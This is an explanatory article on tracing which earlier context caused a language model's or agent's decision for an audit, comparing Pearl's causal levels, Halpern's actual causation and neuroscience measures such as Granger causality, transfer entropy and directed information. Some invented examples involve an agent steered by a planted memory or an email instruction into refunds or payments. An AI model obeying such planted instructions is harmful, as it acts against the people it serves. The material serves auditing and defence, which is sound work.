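# Tracing which earlier context caused a model's decision for an audit

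## The audit question and what "caused" can mean

Causal attribution in a language model is the attempt to identify which part of the text the model read, or which step of its computation, brought about a particular output. It matters most when somebody must answer for the output, such as a decision to refuse a loan or make a payment. An auditor usually has a log of what the model read and wrote, and sometimes has the model itself. Neuroscientists developed statistical measures of directed influence between brain regions that need only recordings, and an auditor might try the same measures on a model's logs. Whether the results would answer the auditor's question depends on what the auditor means by "caused".

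### From context to decision

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and symbols. Its context is everything it can read when it makes a decision, including instructions, messages, retrieved documents, tool results, stored memories and its own earlier text. A neural network turns the context into a probability for each token in a fixed vocabulary. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, the program appends it to the context, and the network runs again on the longer text. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop as ending when the sampler draws a special end-of-text token. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. When it is close to zero, the sampler nearly always picks the most likely token, and the same context gives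 nearly the same answer every time.

Each token position in the network has a long list of numbers, called activations, which the layers update in turn. Much of this work happens at each position separately, but attention gives each position a weighted mixture of information from itself and the positions before it. In an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most language models, attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, according to *Sightline* (2026). Some hybrid models have other layers that do so too. Because no position can attend to later ones, only the last position has access to the whole context, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out, and the model computes the next token's probabilities from that position's activations. If a sentence near the top of the context affects a decision a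 thousand tokens later, its influence came through attention, either directly or through positions in between, including those of text the model itself wrote.

An agent is a model inside a program that acts on the model's output. Some outputs are tool calls, such as a search query or a payment order. The program executes the call, adds the result to the context and runs the model again. It may also save notes to a memory that it loads into later sessions. A trajectory is the ordered record of observations, reasoning and actions in one run. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) warns that the step that executes a harmful action is usually not the step that decided on it, so an audit that examines only the payment order would usually miss the decision behind a harmful payment.

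An agent's past includes more than the text it has read. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) separates the history the agent can see from the state of its environment. Suppose an early mistake left a line in the history and also corrupted a database. Deleting the line and continuing the run shows the effect of having read about the mistake, but the database is still corrupted and still affects the run.

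### An invented refund

In an invented case, a shop's support agent receives a question about a delivery date and issues a refund. Its context contains a stored memory praising refunds and, later, an email demanding one. The table gives the probability of a refund under each combination of memory and email, for two versions of the agent.

| In the context | Version 1: either is enough | Version 2: both needed |
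|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Memory alone | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Email alone | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Memory and email | 0.90 | 0.80 |

In the run under audit both items were present and a refund followed. The two versions could leave logs that match word for word.

### Prediction, change and cause

The auditor may want to know what predicts refunds across many logged cases, what someone could alter to change this decision, or what actually caused the refund in this case. These questions correspond roughly to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions: association, intervention and counterfactual. Pearl (2018) argues in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that information from one level alone cannot answer questions at a higher one.

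Association is the level of prediction, and its typical quantity is P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among cases where one observes x. In Pearl's example, shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. An auditor can work at this level by counting how often refunds occur when the memory is present, but the count can be misleading if there are confounders, which are factors that influence both the supposed cause and the outcome. For example, hot weather increases both ice-cream sales and sunburn, so ice-cream sales predict sunburn without causing it. Similarly, if the shop's software saves memories that praise refunds mainly for customers whose parcels came late, and late parcels often lead to refunds, then refunds will accompany those memories in the log even if the memories have no effect.

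Studying the log more closely does not remove this problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp object to the common practice of having a person or a second model read a finished trajectory and name the cause of failure, because the reader cannot tell a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditable agents, extends the point to debate. If all the evidence is observational, debate among any number of agents cannot narrow a verdict about interventions or counterfactuals beyond the bounds set by the evidence and the declared assumptions. If debaters introduce new evidence or assumptions, any further narrowing comes from those additions.

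Intervention means setting a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it, and observing what follows. Pearl writes the resulting probability as P(y | do(x)). A shop cannot tell from old sales figures what will happen if it doubles a price, because earlier price rises happened under other market conditions. To test the refund agent, the auditor deletes the memory, leaves everything else unchanged and runs the model many times. Late parcels can no longer distort the comparison, because the auditor, not the shop's software, now decides whether the memory is present.

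The result of the test also depends on which mediators the auditor leaves in place. A mediator is a variable through which a cause has its effect, as smoke carries the effect of a kitchen fire to the alarm. Suppose the memory led the model to write in its reasoning that this customer ought to have a refund. If the auditor deletes the memory but keeps that sentence, the model may well grant the refund anyway. The test then measures only the memory's effect apart from the sentence. That is a legitimate quantity, but an auditor who reports it as the memory's whole effect will wrongly conclude that the memory didn't cause the refund.

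The same distinctions apply inside the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is *the* refusal mechanism. Asking which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt it had complied with is a counterfactual question.

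A counterfactual concerns a case that has already happened. Pearl writes it as P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′), the probability that the outcome would have been y had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′. For example, a controlled trial cannot settle whether aspirin stopped one patient's headache, because nobody can rerun the same patient without the drug. With a language model, one very nearly can rerun the same case, and the undisputed method at temperature zero is to change the prompt and run the model again.

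Researchers disagree about what a counterfactual requires when a model samples its output randomly. Chatzi and colleagues hold that a true counterfactual must reuse the sampler's randomness from the original run. In their example, a model names blue as its favourite colour and adds that it is the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and lets the model continue with fresh randomness, it thanks the user for asking, whereas with the original randomness it says that purple is the colour of lavender. Their method stores the state of the random number generator at each token. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) takes a similar view but infers the randomness afterwards from the text. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) argues instead that a fresh run is enough, because the sampler is meant to be random and its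 draw on one prompt gives no information about what it would have drawn on another. Beckers adds that different sampling mechanisms can produce identical output probabilities but opposite counterfactuals.

The choice of convention hardly matters for the refund in version 1, if the decision is treated as a single draw between refund and no refund. Beckers's answer to "would there have been a refund without the email?" is 0.80. The mechanism of Chatzi and colleagues gives 0.80/0.90, or about 0.89, because the refund that did occur is evidence of a draw that favoured refunds. No mechanism consistent with the table can give less than about 0.78, because at least 0.90 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.70 of all draws must give a refund both with and without the email, and 0.70/0.90 is about 0.78. If the probability had been 0.50 both with and without the email, the answer could have been anything from 0 to 1, and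 an auditor would have to state which convention the figure rests on.

Beckers also proves that, on this account, Pearl's three levels give the same probabilities when the question concerns the whole prompt, because the prompt is the model's only input and nothing can confound its effect. This result is of limited help in an audit because an auditor asks about a piece of the prompt, and pieces appear together in the logs, as the memory and the late parcels do.

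### When two causes are present

An auditor who knows what would have happened without the email may still not know what caused the refund. Courts commonly use a "but-for" test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred without the act. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a forest fire to show where this test fails. An arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest, lightning strikes a tree, and the forest burns. If either one alone would have burned the forest, the two are redundant and neither passes the test, because the fire would have happened without it. If the fire needed both, they act in synergy and both pass. Version 1 of the refund agent is close to the redundant case, except that adding the email to the memory still raises the probability of a refund a little, and Version 2 is the synergistic case.

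Halpern's definition of an actual cause has three conditions. The candidate cause and the outcome must both have happened. Changing the candidate in some way, while holding a chosen set of other facts (possibly none) as they actually were, must prevent the outcome. And no smaller part of the candidate may meet the first two conditions by itself. In the redundant fire, the match and the lightning are therefore the cause together, and each is part of it. Earlier versions of the definition, by Halpern and Pearl, called each one a cause because they let the analyst suppose that the other had not happened.

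Holding actual facts fixed also helps in a second example. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without Suzy's throw, so her throw is not a cause under the but-for test. But Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. Halpern points out that a model recording only who threw and whether the bottle broke has the same form as the redundant fire example, so the model must also record whose rock hit. The refund table lacks the same kind of information. If the agent had already committed to a refund because of the memory before it opened the email, the memory corresponds to Suzy's throw and the email to Billy's, but only the trajectory can show that this happened.

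A definition of causation cannot settle an audit by itself. Halpern concedes that no definition can be convincingly shown to be the right one, and the verdict depends on which variables the analyst puts into the model. Computation also limits what an audit can do. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that provably finds every actual cause under Halpern's definition, given a causal model, and shows that the method is practical for random networks of up to 15 yes-or-no variables. A context can contain many thousands of tokens, so an auditor who wants this kind of answer first has to use judgement to divide the context into a few large pieces.

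### Three kinds of connectivity

The word "connected" is similarly ambiguous in neuroscience. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring between parts of the brain, functional connectivity is the statistical dependence between their activity, and effective connectivity is the influence that one part exerts on another. Knowing the wiring is not enough to determine the influence. Colombo and Weinberger (2017), in *Discovering Brain Mechanisms Using Network Analysis and Causal Modeling*, give the example of the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists have its full wiring diagram, with 302 neurons and more than 7,000 connections, but can still hardly predict what the worm will do. Statistical dependence is not enough either, since two regions may become active together because a third drives both.

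The obvious way to establish that one brain region influences another is to stimulate or silence the first and watch the second, but researchers can seldom do this in people. Much human data comes from outside the skull, through techniques such as electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp, or functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow. According to *Critical elements for connectivity analysis of brain networks* (Faber, Antoneli and colleagues, 2019), recordings from deep inside the brain usually come from surgical patients, people with implanted stimulators, volunteers for brain-computer interfaces, or animals. Researchers also cannot return a brain to an earlier state and run it again with one signal removed.

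Measures that work on recordings are therefore appealing. Granger causality tests whether one signal's past improves predictions of a second signal beyond what the second signal's own past provides, and transfer entropy measures something similar in terms of information. Despite the name "Granger causality", Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, class both as directed *functional* connectivity, because they detect statistical dependence with an order in time. Dynamic causal modelling aims to estimate effective connectivity. It fits equations for hidden, interacting sources to the recordings, so its causal content comes from the equations that the researcher proposes.

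An auditor who holds a language model's weights is in a much better position than a neuroscientist, because the model's connections are all known and software can record every activation exactly. The auditor can copy the model, remove the email from its context and run it a thousand times, or overwrite an activation halfway through the computation. Structural causal modelling, the framework behind Halpern's definition, can also be applied to a single pass through a transformer, because the pass has no loops. Brain regions largely influence each other in both directions, and Friston and colleagues note that such loops rule out the framework.

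The copy has to include everything that can affect the continuation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored a simulated agent environment from identical snapshots and found that some continuations departed from the original run, because the snapshots had left out the current position in a stream of random numbers. Often the auditor has no copy at all. If the provider has retired the model or will not allow reruns, the auditor has only the logs and must infer influence from them, as a neuroscientist does from recordings.

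## How directed measures are defined and computed

Directed measures compare two predictions of the same event, one made with information about a possible cause and one made without it. An auditor with only logs could treat what an agent read as a series X and what it did as a series Y, then compute how much X's past improves the prediction of Y. Granger causality, transfer entropy and directed information all work this way, with progressively weaker assumptions about the data. Dynamic causal modelling works differently and is described after them.

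### Granger causality

The economist Clive Granger published his test in 1969, building on an idea of the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The analyst fits two linear regressions. The first predicts Y from its own last p values, and the second adds the last q values of X:

Y<sub>t</sub> = a<sub>0</sub> + a<sub>1</sub>Y<sub>t−1</sub> + … + a<sub>p</sub>Y<sub>t−p</sub> + e<sub>t</sub>

Y<sub>t</sub> = a′<sub>0</sub> + a′<sub>1</sub>Y<sub>t−1</sub> + … + a′<sub>p</sub>Y<sub>t−p</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>X<sub>t−1</sub> + … + b<sub>q</sub>X<sub>t−q</sub> + e′<sub>t</sub>

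The a's and b's are fitted coefficients, and e and e′ are the errors that remain. Granger causality from X to Y is the logarithm of the ratio of the error variances:

F<sub>X→Y</sub> = ln [ var(e) / var(e′) ]

F is zero if X's past does not reduce the error variance, and ln 2, or about 0.69, if it halves the variance. F cannot be negative, because the second regression can always set the b's to zero and match the first. Swapping X and Y gives F in the other direction, and F can be positive in both directions at once.

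The method assumes that the relations are linear and stationary (constant over time), and that p and q are large enough. It has a ready-made significance test, because the estimate from a long record follows a known chi-square distribution when X's past does not improve the prediction (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2009, *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*). Granger's own definition was more demanding than the two regressions. It compared a prediction from all the information in the universe with a prediction from everything except X (Schamberg and Coleman, 2018, *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy*).

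Text suits these regressions badly. The numbers that a program assigns to tokens are arbitrary labels, so a linear regression on them means nothing.

### Transfer entropy

Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed a measure in 2000 that uses probabilities in place of regressions. It relies on entropy, written H, which is average uncertainty in bits: 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome. Transfer entropy is the uncertainty about Y's next value given Y's past, minus the uncertainty that remains when one also knows X's past. Written out in full, it is

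T<sub>X→Y</sub> = Σ p(y<sub>t+1</sub>, y<sup>(k)</sup>, x<sup>(l)</sup>) log<sub>2</sub> [ p(y<sub>t+1</sub> | y<sup>(k)</sup>, x<sup>(l)</sup>) / p(y<sub>t+1</sub> | y<sup>(k)</sup>) ]

Here y<sub>t+1</sub> is Y's next value, y<sup>(k)</sup> is Y's last k values and x<sup>(l)</sup> is X's last l values. The sum runs over every combination of the three. The formula works for categories such as words and does not assume linearity, but it does assume stationarity. k must also be large enough to include all the past values of Y that affect its next value.

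Suppose X is a series of fair coin tosses, written as 0s and 1s, and Y copies X one step later. Y's past contains only older tosses, so without X the uncertainty about Y's next value is 1 bit. Knowing X's latest value reduces this uncertainty to 0, so T<sub>X→Y</sub> = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. In the other direction, the uncertainty about X's next value is 1 bit with or without Y's past, so T<sub>Y→X</sub> = 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

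The result depends on X being random. If X alternated between 0 and 1, Y's own past would predict Y perfectly, so the transfer entropy would be zero in both directions even though Y was still copying X. Schreiber found a similar case when simulating a chain of units in which each drives the next. At one coupling strength, the units settled into a repeating two-step pattern. The mutual information between neighbours, which measures statistical dependence, was then 1 bit, but the transfer entropy was zero. Schreiber considered the zero correct because the units were no longer producing or exchanging new information, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know what was driving each unit.

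For Gaussian data, in which any set of values jointly follows a bell curve, the two measures are the same apart from a factor. Barnett and colleagues proved that

F<sub>X→Y</sub> = 2 T<sub>X→Y</sub>

when both use natural logarithms. The entropy of a Gaussian variable depends only on its variance, as ½ ln(2πe · variance), so subtracting one conditional entropy from the other leaves half the logarithm of the variance ratio. In bits, the unit used in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026), halving the error variance corresponds to a transfer entropy of half a bit. Nonlinear versions of Granger causality add nothing for such data, according to *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010), because the linear regressions already capture the whole difference in entropy. Other data can separate the measures. If Y follows the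 square of a symmetric random X, plus noise, transfer entropy detects the dependence and the linear regressions do not.

### Directed information

The information theorist James Massey defined directed information in 1990 for communication channels whose output can affect later input. For two series of length n it is

I(X<sup>n</sup> → Y<sup>n</sup>) = Σ<sub>i=1…n</sub> I(X<sup>i</sup> ; Y<sub>i</sub> | Y<sup>i−1</sup>)

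X<sup>i</sup> stands for the first i values of X, and I(A ; B | C) is the number of bits that A gives about B when C is already known. Massey's version uses only X<sup>i</sup> in the i-th term. Ordinary mutual information between the two series is the same sum, except that each term uses the whole of X, including values that came after Y<sub>i</sub>.

The distinction between directed information and mutual information matters when there is feedback. *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes* (Amblard and Michel, 2009) shows that the mutual information between X and Y is exactly the sum of the directed information from X to Y and the directed information from Y's past back to X. An agent's log is full of feedback, since the agent's search query determines which documents it reads next. Mutual information between what the agent read and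 what it did would therefore count influence in both directions.

Unlike transfer entropy, directed information includes X's value at the same moment as Y<sub>i</sub>, and it is a total over the record, so its definition does not need stationarity. For stationary series, Amblard and Michel show that its long-run average per step equals transfer entropy, computed with unlimited history, plus a term for same-moment dependence. In the coin example, a record of ten steps gives 9 bits from X to Y and 0 bits from Y to X. The total from X to Y is 9 bits because the first value of Y copies a toss made before the record began.

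### Conditioning on a third series

A third series, Z, may drive both X and Y. Each measure has a conditional version that puts Z into both of the predictions, so that X gets credit only for what it adds to Z. For Granger causality, Z's past goes into both regressions. Conditional transfer entropy is

T<sub>X→Y|Z</sub> = H(Y<sub>t+1</sub> | past of Y and Z) − H(Y<sub>t+1</sub> | past of Y, Z and X)

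For directed information, each term of the sum also conditions on Z<sup>i</sup>, the values of Z up to the current moment. The information theorist Gerhard Kramer called this causal conditioning because it excludes later values of Z.

Suppose Z is the series of coin tosses, X copies Z after one step, and Y copies Z after two. X predicts Y perfectly, so the plain transfer entropy is 1 bit, although X has no effect on Y. Z's last two values are already enough to predict Y, so the conditional transfer entropy is 0. An auditor could likewise condition on late parcels in the refund example, if the log records which parcels were late.

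Conditioning can also raise the value. *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems* (Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya, 2008) studies cellular automata, rows of cells that update according to their own state and their neighbours'. Under one rule, at many points, a cell's neighbour gave no information about the cell's next state when considered alone, but about 1 bit after conditioning on the other neighbour.

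### Dynamic causal modelling

Dynamic causal modelling starts from equations that the researcher proposes for a hidden system. The standard state equation for fMRI is

ds/dt = (A + Σ<sub>j</sub> u<sub>j</sub>B<sup>(j)</sup>) s + Cu

The list s holds the hidden activity of each brain region, and ds/dt is its rate of change. The list u holds the experimental inputs, such as whether a picture is on the screen or the subject is paying attention. Matrix A contains the fixed couplings between regions, B<sup>(j)</sup> the change in those couplings when input j is on, and C the direct effect of the inputs on each region. If the coupling from a visual region to a parietal one is 0.2 in A, and the matching entry for attention in B is 0.3, the visual region drives the parietal one with strength 0.2 when the subject is not paying attention and 0.5 when the subject is. *Inferring the Dysconnection Syndrome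 in Schizophrenia* stresses that the pattern of connections in A is a hypothesis, and that the equation describes states of a network, not physiology.

An observation model links the hidden activity to the data:

recording = g(s) + noise

For fMRI, g describes how neural activity changes blood flow. For EEG, it describes how electrical activity in the brain reaches the scalp.

The researcher then fits several models to the same data. In *Decreasing predictability of visual motion enhances feed-forward processing in visual cortex*, for example, the competing models share one observation model and differ in their connections. The researcher compares them by their model evidence, p(data | model), which is the probability of the recordings averaged over all the parameter values the model allows, weighted by how plausible each value was beforehand. An extra connection spreads this average over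 more possibilities, so it lowers the evidence unless it improves the fit enough to compensate. The exact value usually can't be computed, so software maximises a lower bound on its logarithm instead, as in *Handedness is related to neural mechanisms underlying hemispheric lateralization of face processing*. If two models were equally plausible beforehand and their log evidence differs by 3, the better one is about e<sup>3</sup>, or 20, times as probable as the other.

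The couplings link hidden states, not recorded responses, so a model can include a source that nobody recorded, which a standard Granger analysis cannot do. Friston and colleagues give an example from research on how anaesthesia causes loss of consciousness. A model with an unrecorded source in the thalamus, deep in the brain, explained the data better than models restricted to the recorded cortical signals.

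The comparison ranks only the wirings on the researcher's list, and the best of them may still be wrong. In *Effective connectivity*, Valdes-Sosa, Roebroeck and colleagues (2011) defend such models as essential for finding effective connectivity, but require checks that the data can determine the parameters. The method is of little use for auditing a language model. An auditor who has the weights already has the wiring and activations that the method is meant to infer. If only logs are available, the auditor would have to invent a few coupled equations to stand in for a network with billions of weights.

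### One decision or the average

The predictive measures defined above are averages over all possible outcomes. Schamberg and Coleman separate three questions: whether X influences Y in general, whether this value of X caused this value of Y, and whether this value of X changes the probabilities of Y's next value. Averaging is enough to answer only the first, while an audit of a single decision is about the other two.

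Lizier and colleagues obtain a value for each event by taking the logarithm from Schreiber's formula without averaging it:

t<sub>X→Y</sub> = log<sub>2</sub> [ p(y<sub>t+1</sub> | y<sup>(k)</sup>, x<sup>(l)</sup>) / p(y<sub>t+1</sub> | y<sup>(k)</sup>) ]

This is local, or pointwise, transfer entropy, and its average over all events is ordinary transfer entropy. The local value is negative when X's past made the actual outcome less likely, and Lizier and colleagues call such a source misleading. In one of their automata, taking a neighbour into account lowered the probability of what the cell actually did next from 0.16 to 0.038, giving a local value of −2.05 bits. *Local Granger Causality* (2020) gives similar local values for Gaussian series, and they are exact. The sum of the local terms of directed information over a run is the run's directed information density.

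Schamberg and Coleman object that nobody knows how to read a negative value as evidence for or against a causal link. Their alternative keeps the actual past fixed but averages over the outcomes that could have followed:

C<sub>X→Y</sub> = Σ<sub>y</sub> p(y | past of Y and X) log<sub>2</sub> [ p(y | past of Y and X) / p(y | past of Y) ]

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, so it is never negative. If X and Y do not affect each other within the same step, its expected sum over time is the directed information.

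The table compares the two approaches on an invented story, with probabilities taken from an example in *A Sample Path Measure of Causal Influence* (Schamberg and Coleman, 2018). One message in five is urgent, and an agent escalates 90% of urgent messages and 50% of the others. Someone who didn't know whether a message was urgent would put the chance of escalation at 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58.

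| Message | Outcome | Share of cases | Local value (bits) | Sample-path value (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Escalated | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.363 |
| Urgent | Not escalated | 0.02 | −2.07 | 0.363 |
| Not urgent | Escalated | 0.40 | −0.21 | 0.019 |
| Not urgent | Not escalated | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.019 |

Both columns average 0.088 bits, and an auditor who had only that figure would report the same thing about all four cases.

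Averages are least useful when the cause is rare. Suppose one email in a thousand contains a planted instruction that always triggers a payment, and the agent pays in 1% of the other cases. When the instruction is present, the local and sample-path values are both about 6.5 bits. The average over all cases is less than 0.007 bits, which an auditor could easily dismiss as noise.

The local value is closer to what an audit needs, because it depends on the decision that was actually made. The sample-path value shows how far the message shifted the agent's probabilities, but a large shift need not favour any particular outcome. A message that turns a near-certain result into a coin toss has changed the probabilities a lot, but one can hardly say that it caused heads. Neither value is a counterfactual, because the comparison figure of 0.58 in the table is a forecast made without knowing whether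 the message was urgent. If the same message had not been urgent, the chance of escalation would have been 0.50, assuming that urgent messages differ from the rest in no other relevant way. Schamberg and Coleman accept that their second question needs counterfactuals, for which Granger's framework has no clear method. They also define a version of their measure in which someone sets X by intervention, but it agrees with the observational version only in some systems.

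### Estimating the measures from data

All these formulas need probabilities, which an auditor has to estimate from many cases. This applies even to local values, because, as Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014) stress in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, a value for one event still requires probabilities that represent all possible events. The data must therefore contain repetition, either from many runs or from a long record whose statistics do not change, so one log of one decision is not enough. Repetition is easier to get from artificial systems, because researchers can often run them many times.

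The simplest estimator counts how often each combination of values occurs, but the number of possible combinations soon exceeds the available data. Ten past values from each of two yes-or-no series give about a million possible histories. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one past token from each series and one next token give 10<sup>15</sup> combinations, nearly all of which will be missing from any log. Wibral and colleagues warn that counting almost inevitably produces serious bias, so an estimate above zero may be due to bias alone. Conditioning on more variables makes the problem worse, and Schreiber wrote of "immense numerical problems" when there are many. Kernel and nearest-neighbour estimators pool similar histories to reduce the data needed, but Barnett and colleagues note that they may introduce their own assumptions.

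Schamberg and Coleman identify a less obvious source of bias. Even if X and Y together depend only on the previous step, Y alone may depend on its entire past, because older values of Y contain information about X. If the prediction without X uses too short a history, it will be worse than it should be, and the difference will be attributed to X. To estimate their own measure, they run two predictors on the data, one with access to X and one without, and compute the divergence between their forecasts at each step. They prove a bound on the accumulated error that depends on how well the predictors perform.

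Neural estimators turn the task into an optimisation problem. Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, lists three: MINE for mutual information, DINE for directed information and TREET for transfer entropy. MINE uses a formula for the divergence between two distributions P and Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = max<sub>f</sub> { average of f under P − ln(average of e<sup>f</sup> under Q) }

For mutual information, P is the distribution of real pairs of X and Y, and Q is the distribution of randomly shuffled pairs. The function f is a neural network trained to score real pairs higher than shuffled ones. DINE adds a recurrent network to handle memory, and TREET uses a transformer. Apart from sampling error, a badly trained f can only make the estimated divergence too low. But transfer entropy is a difference between two mutual informations, so subtracting one such estimate from another can give a result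 that is too high or too low.

Surrogate data help show whether an estimate is more than bias. The analyst breaks the link between X and Y while keeping each series' own structure, then recomputes the measure, and repeats this many times. With a thousand logged cases, an auditor could pair each email with the decision from a different case and do this 999 times. If nine of the shuffled results are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01. A dependence due to a confounder will also pass this test, because shuffling removes it as well as any real effect.

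### Language-model inference as Granger-causal

Bai applies these measures to language models in theory. The paper treats a model as a communication channel from prompt to output, with feedback because the model also reads its own text. Because the model predicts each token from earlier ones, Bai identifies next-token prediction with Granger-causal inference and compares the context window to the limited history in transfer entropy. For training, the paper uses directed information, which is an average. For one run it uses the density:

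Σ<sub>k</sub> log [ p(token k | prompt, earlier output) / p(token k | earlier output) ]

Bai proves that this sum never falls in expectation as the text grows, although the term for a single token can be negative.

Bai also suggests that a transformer already estimates directed information when it learns to predict the next token. For an auditor this is only half true, because the model computes the numerator of each fraction whenever it runs but does not output the denominator. The denominator is the probability of the same token when the prompt is unknown, averaged over all the prompts that might have been there.

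The paper places Granger causality on the first of Pearl's three levels, association. Bai concludes that a model trained only on passively collected text cannot, on its own, carry out genuine interventions or counterfactual reasoning. This conclusion concerns what models can work out about the world, and an auditor can still intervene on a model by changing its prompt. But an auditor who computes directed information from logs alone faces the same limit when asking whether one piece of the context caused a decision.

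## Theoretical objections: confounding, redundancy and synergy

The objections in this section concern how directed measures are defined, not how hard they are to estimate, so an auditor with unlimited data would still face them. Most come with an example built from a few coin tosses, which is small enough to check by hand and leaves no dispute about what affects what.

### Common drivers

Take again the system in which random bits, now called U, reach X after one step and Y after two:

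X<sub>t</sub> = U<sub>t−1</sub>  and  Y<sub>t</sub> = U<sub>t−2</sub>

The transfer entropy from X to Y is 1 bit, although overwriting X would not change Y. Recordings of X and Y would have exactly the same statistics in a system without U, where X is itself a series of coin tosses and Y copies it. No formula applied to those recordings can therefore distinguish the two systems, but overwriting X would, because it would change Y only in the second.

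As before, conditioning on U reduces the transfer entropy to zero, but only if U was recorded. *Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) uses the same correction and states its assumption that no unrecorded variable drives both series. If a random one in ten of the recorded bits is wrong, conditioning removes only part of the false transfer and leaves 0.47 bits, because X still reveals which bits are wrong.

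A zero after conditioning can also mean that X affects Y through the variable the analyst conditioned on. *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings* (2015) treats this as an advantage. Its causation entropy, another name for conditional transfer entropy, is close to zero for an indirect link where plain transfer entropy is positive. This is useful for mapping direct connections, but in an audit it can hide the influence of earlier context, just as deleting the refund agent's memory while keeping the reasoning it prompted can hide the memory's influence.

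### Exclusive-or systems

The exclusive-or of two bits, written ⊕, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. In *Information Flows?*, James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2016) use it to build one system in which transfer entropy is too high and another in which it is too low.

In the system with two series, X is a series of coin tosses, Y starts with a coin toss, and after that

Y<sub>t</sub> = X<sub>t−1</sub> ⊕ Y<sub>t−1</sub>

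Neither X's past nor Y's past alone gives any information about Y's next value, but together they give 1 bit. Transfer entropy assigns the whole bit to X, but one could equally start from X's past and assign the whole bit to Y's past. James and colleagues define flow as information in Y that comes solely from X's past, so by their definition nothing flows from X to Y here. Flipping X at any step still flips Y at the next, so transfer entropy gives the right answer if an auditor only wants to know whether X makes a difference.

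The system with three series is more worrying for an audit. X and Y are independent coin tosses and

Z<sub>t</sub> = X<sub>t−1</sub> ⊕ Y<sub>t−1</sub>

Flipping either input always flips Z, but the transfer entropy to Z is 0 bits from X and 0 bits from Y. An agent behaves in much the same way if it pays an invoice only when a random code in an email matches one in its memory. Neither code alone predicts whether it will pay. Conditional transfer entropy does detect the influence. It is 1 bit from X when Y is known, and 1 bit from Y when X is known. These scores add up to 2 bits, but the outcome has only 1 bit of uncertainty, so an auditor cannot treat them as shares of responsibility.

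Both results follow from what conditioning does. Analysts often describe it as removing a variable's influence, but it can also add dependence. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, makes this explicit by splitting what two sources tell us about a target into four amounts: redundant information R, which either source provides; unique information U<sub>1</sub> and U<sub>2</sub>, which only one of them provides; and synergistic information S, which only the pair provides. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, illustrate redundancy with two letters containing the same message, and synergy with an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it. In these terms,

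I(X<sub>1</sub> ; Y) = R + U<sub>1</sub>

I(X<sub>1</sub> ; Y | X<sub>2</sub>) = U<sub>1</sub> + S

Conditioning on X<sub>2</sub> takes out R and puts in S. Since transfer entropy conditions on Y's past, it mixes X's unique information with whatever X's past and Y's past provide only jointly. James, Masante Ayala and colleagues (2018), in *Modes of Information Flow*, show the effect in three small systems:

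| Rule for Y's next value | Information from X's last value alone | The same, once Y's last value is known |
|---|---|---|
| Copy X, a coin toss | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Reverse X and Y, which always agree | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Take X ⊕ Y | 0 bits | 1 bit |

### Feedback

When two parts of a system influence each other, analysts often compare the Granger causality in the two directions and take the direction with the larger value as the main direction of flow. In *Is the direction of greater Granger causal influence* (2015), Venkatesh and Grover gave a counterexample based on a communication scheme that Schalkwijk and Kailath devised in the 1960s. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover explain it in detail in *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2020).

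Alice wants to send Bob a number, say 10, over a noisy channel, and Bob can reply over a noiseless one. Alice sends 10, noise adds 2, and Bob replies with his estimate, 12. Alice then sends the correction, −2. Noise turns this into −3, and Bob adds half of it to his estimate, giving 10.5. Alice sends −0.5, noise turns it into −1.5, and Bob adds a third of it, giving 10. Bob's error after each round is the average of all the noise so far, so his estimate approaches Alice's number.

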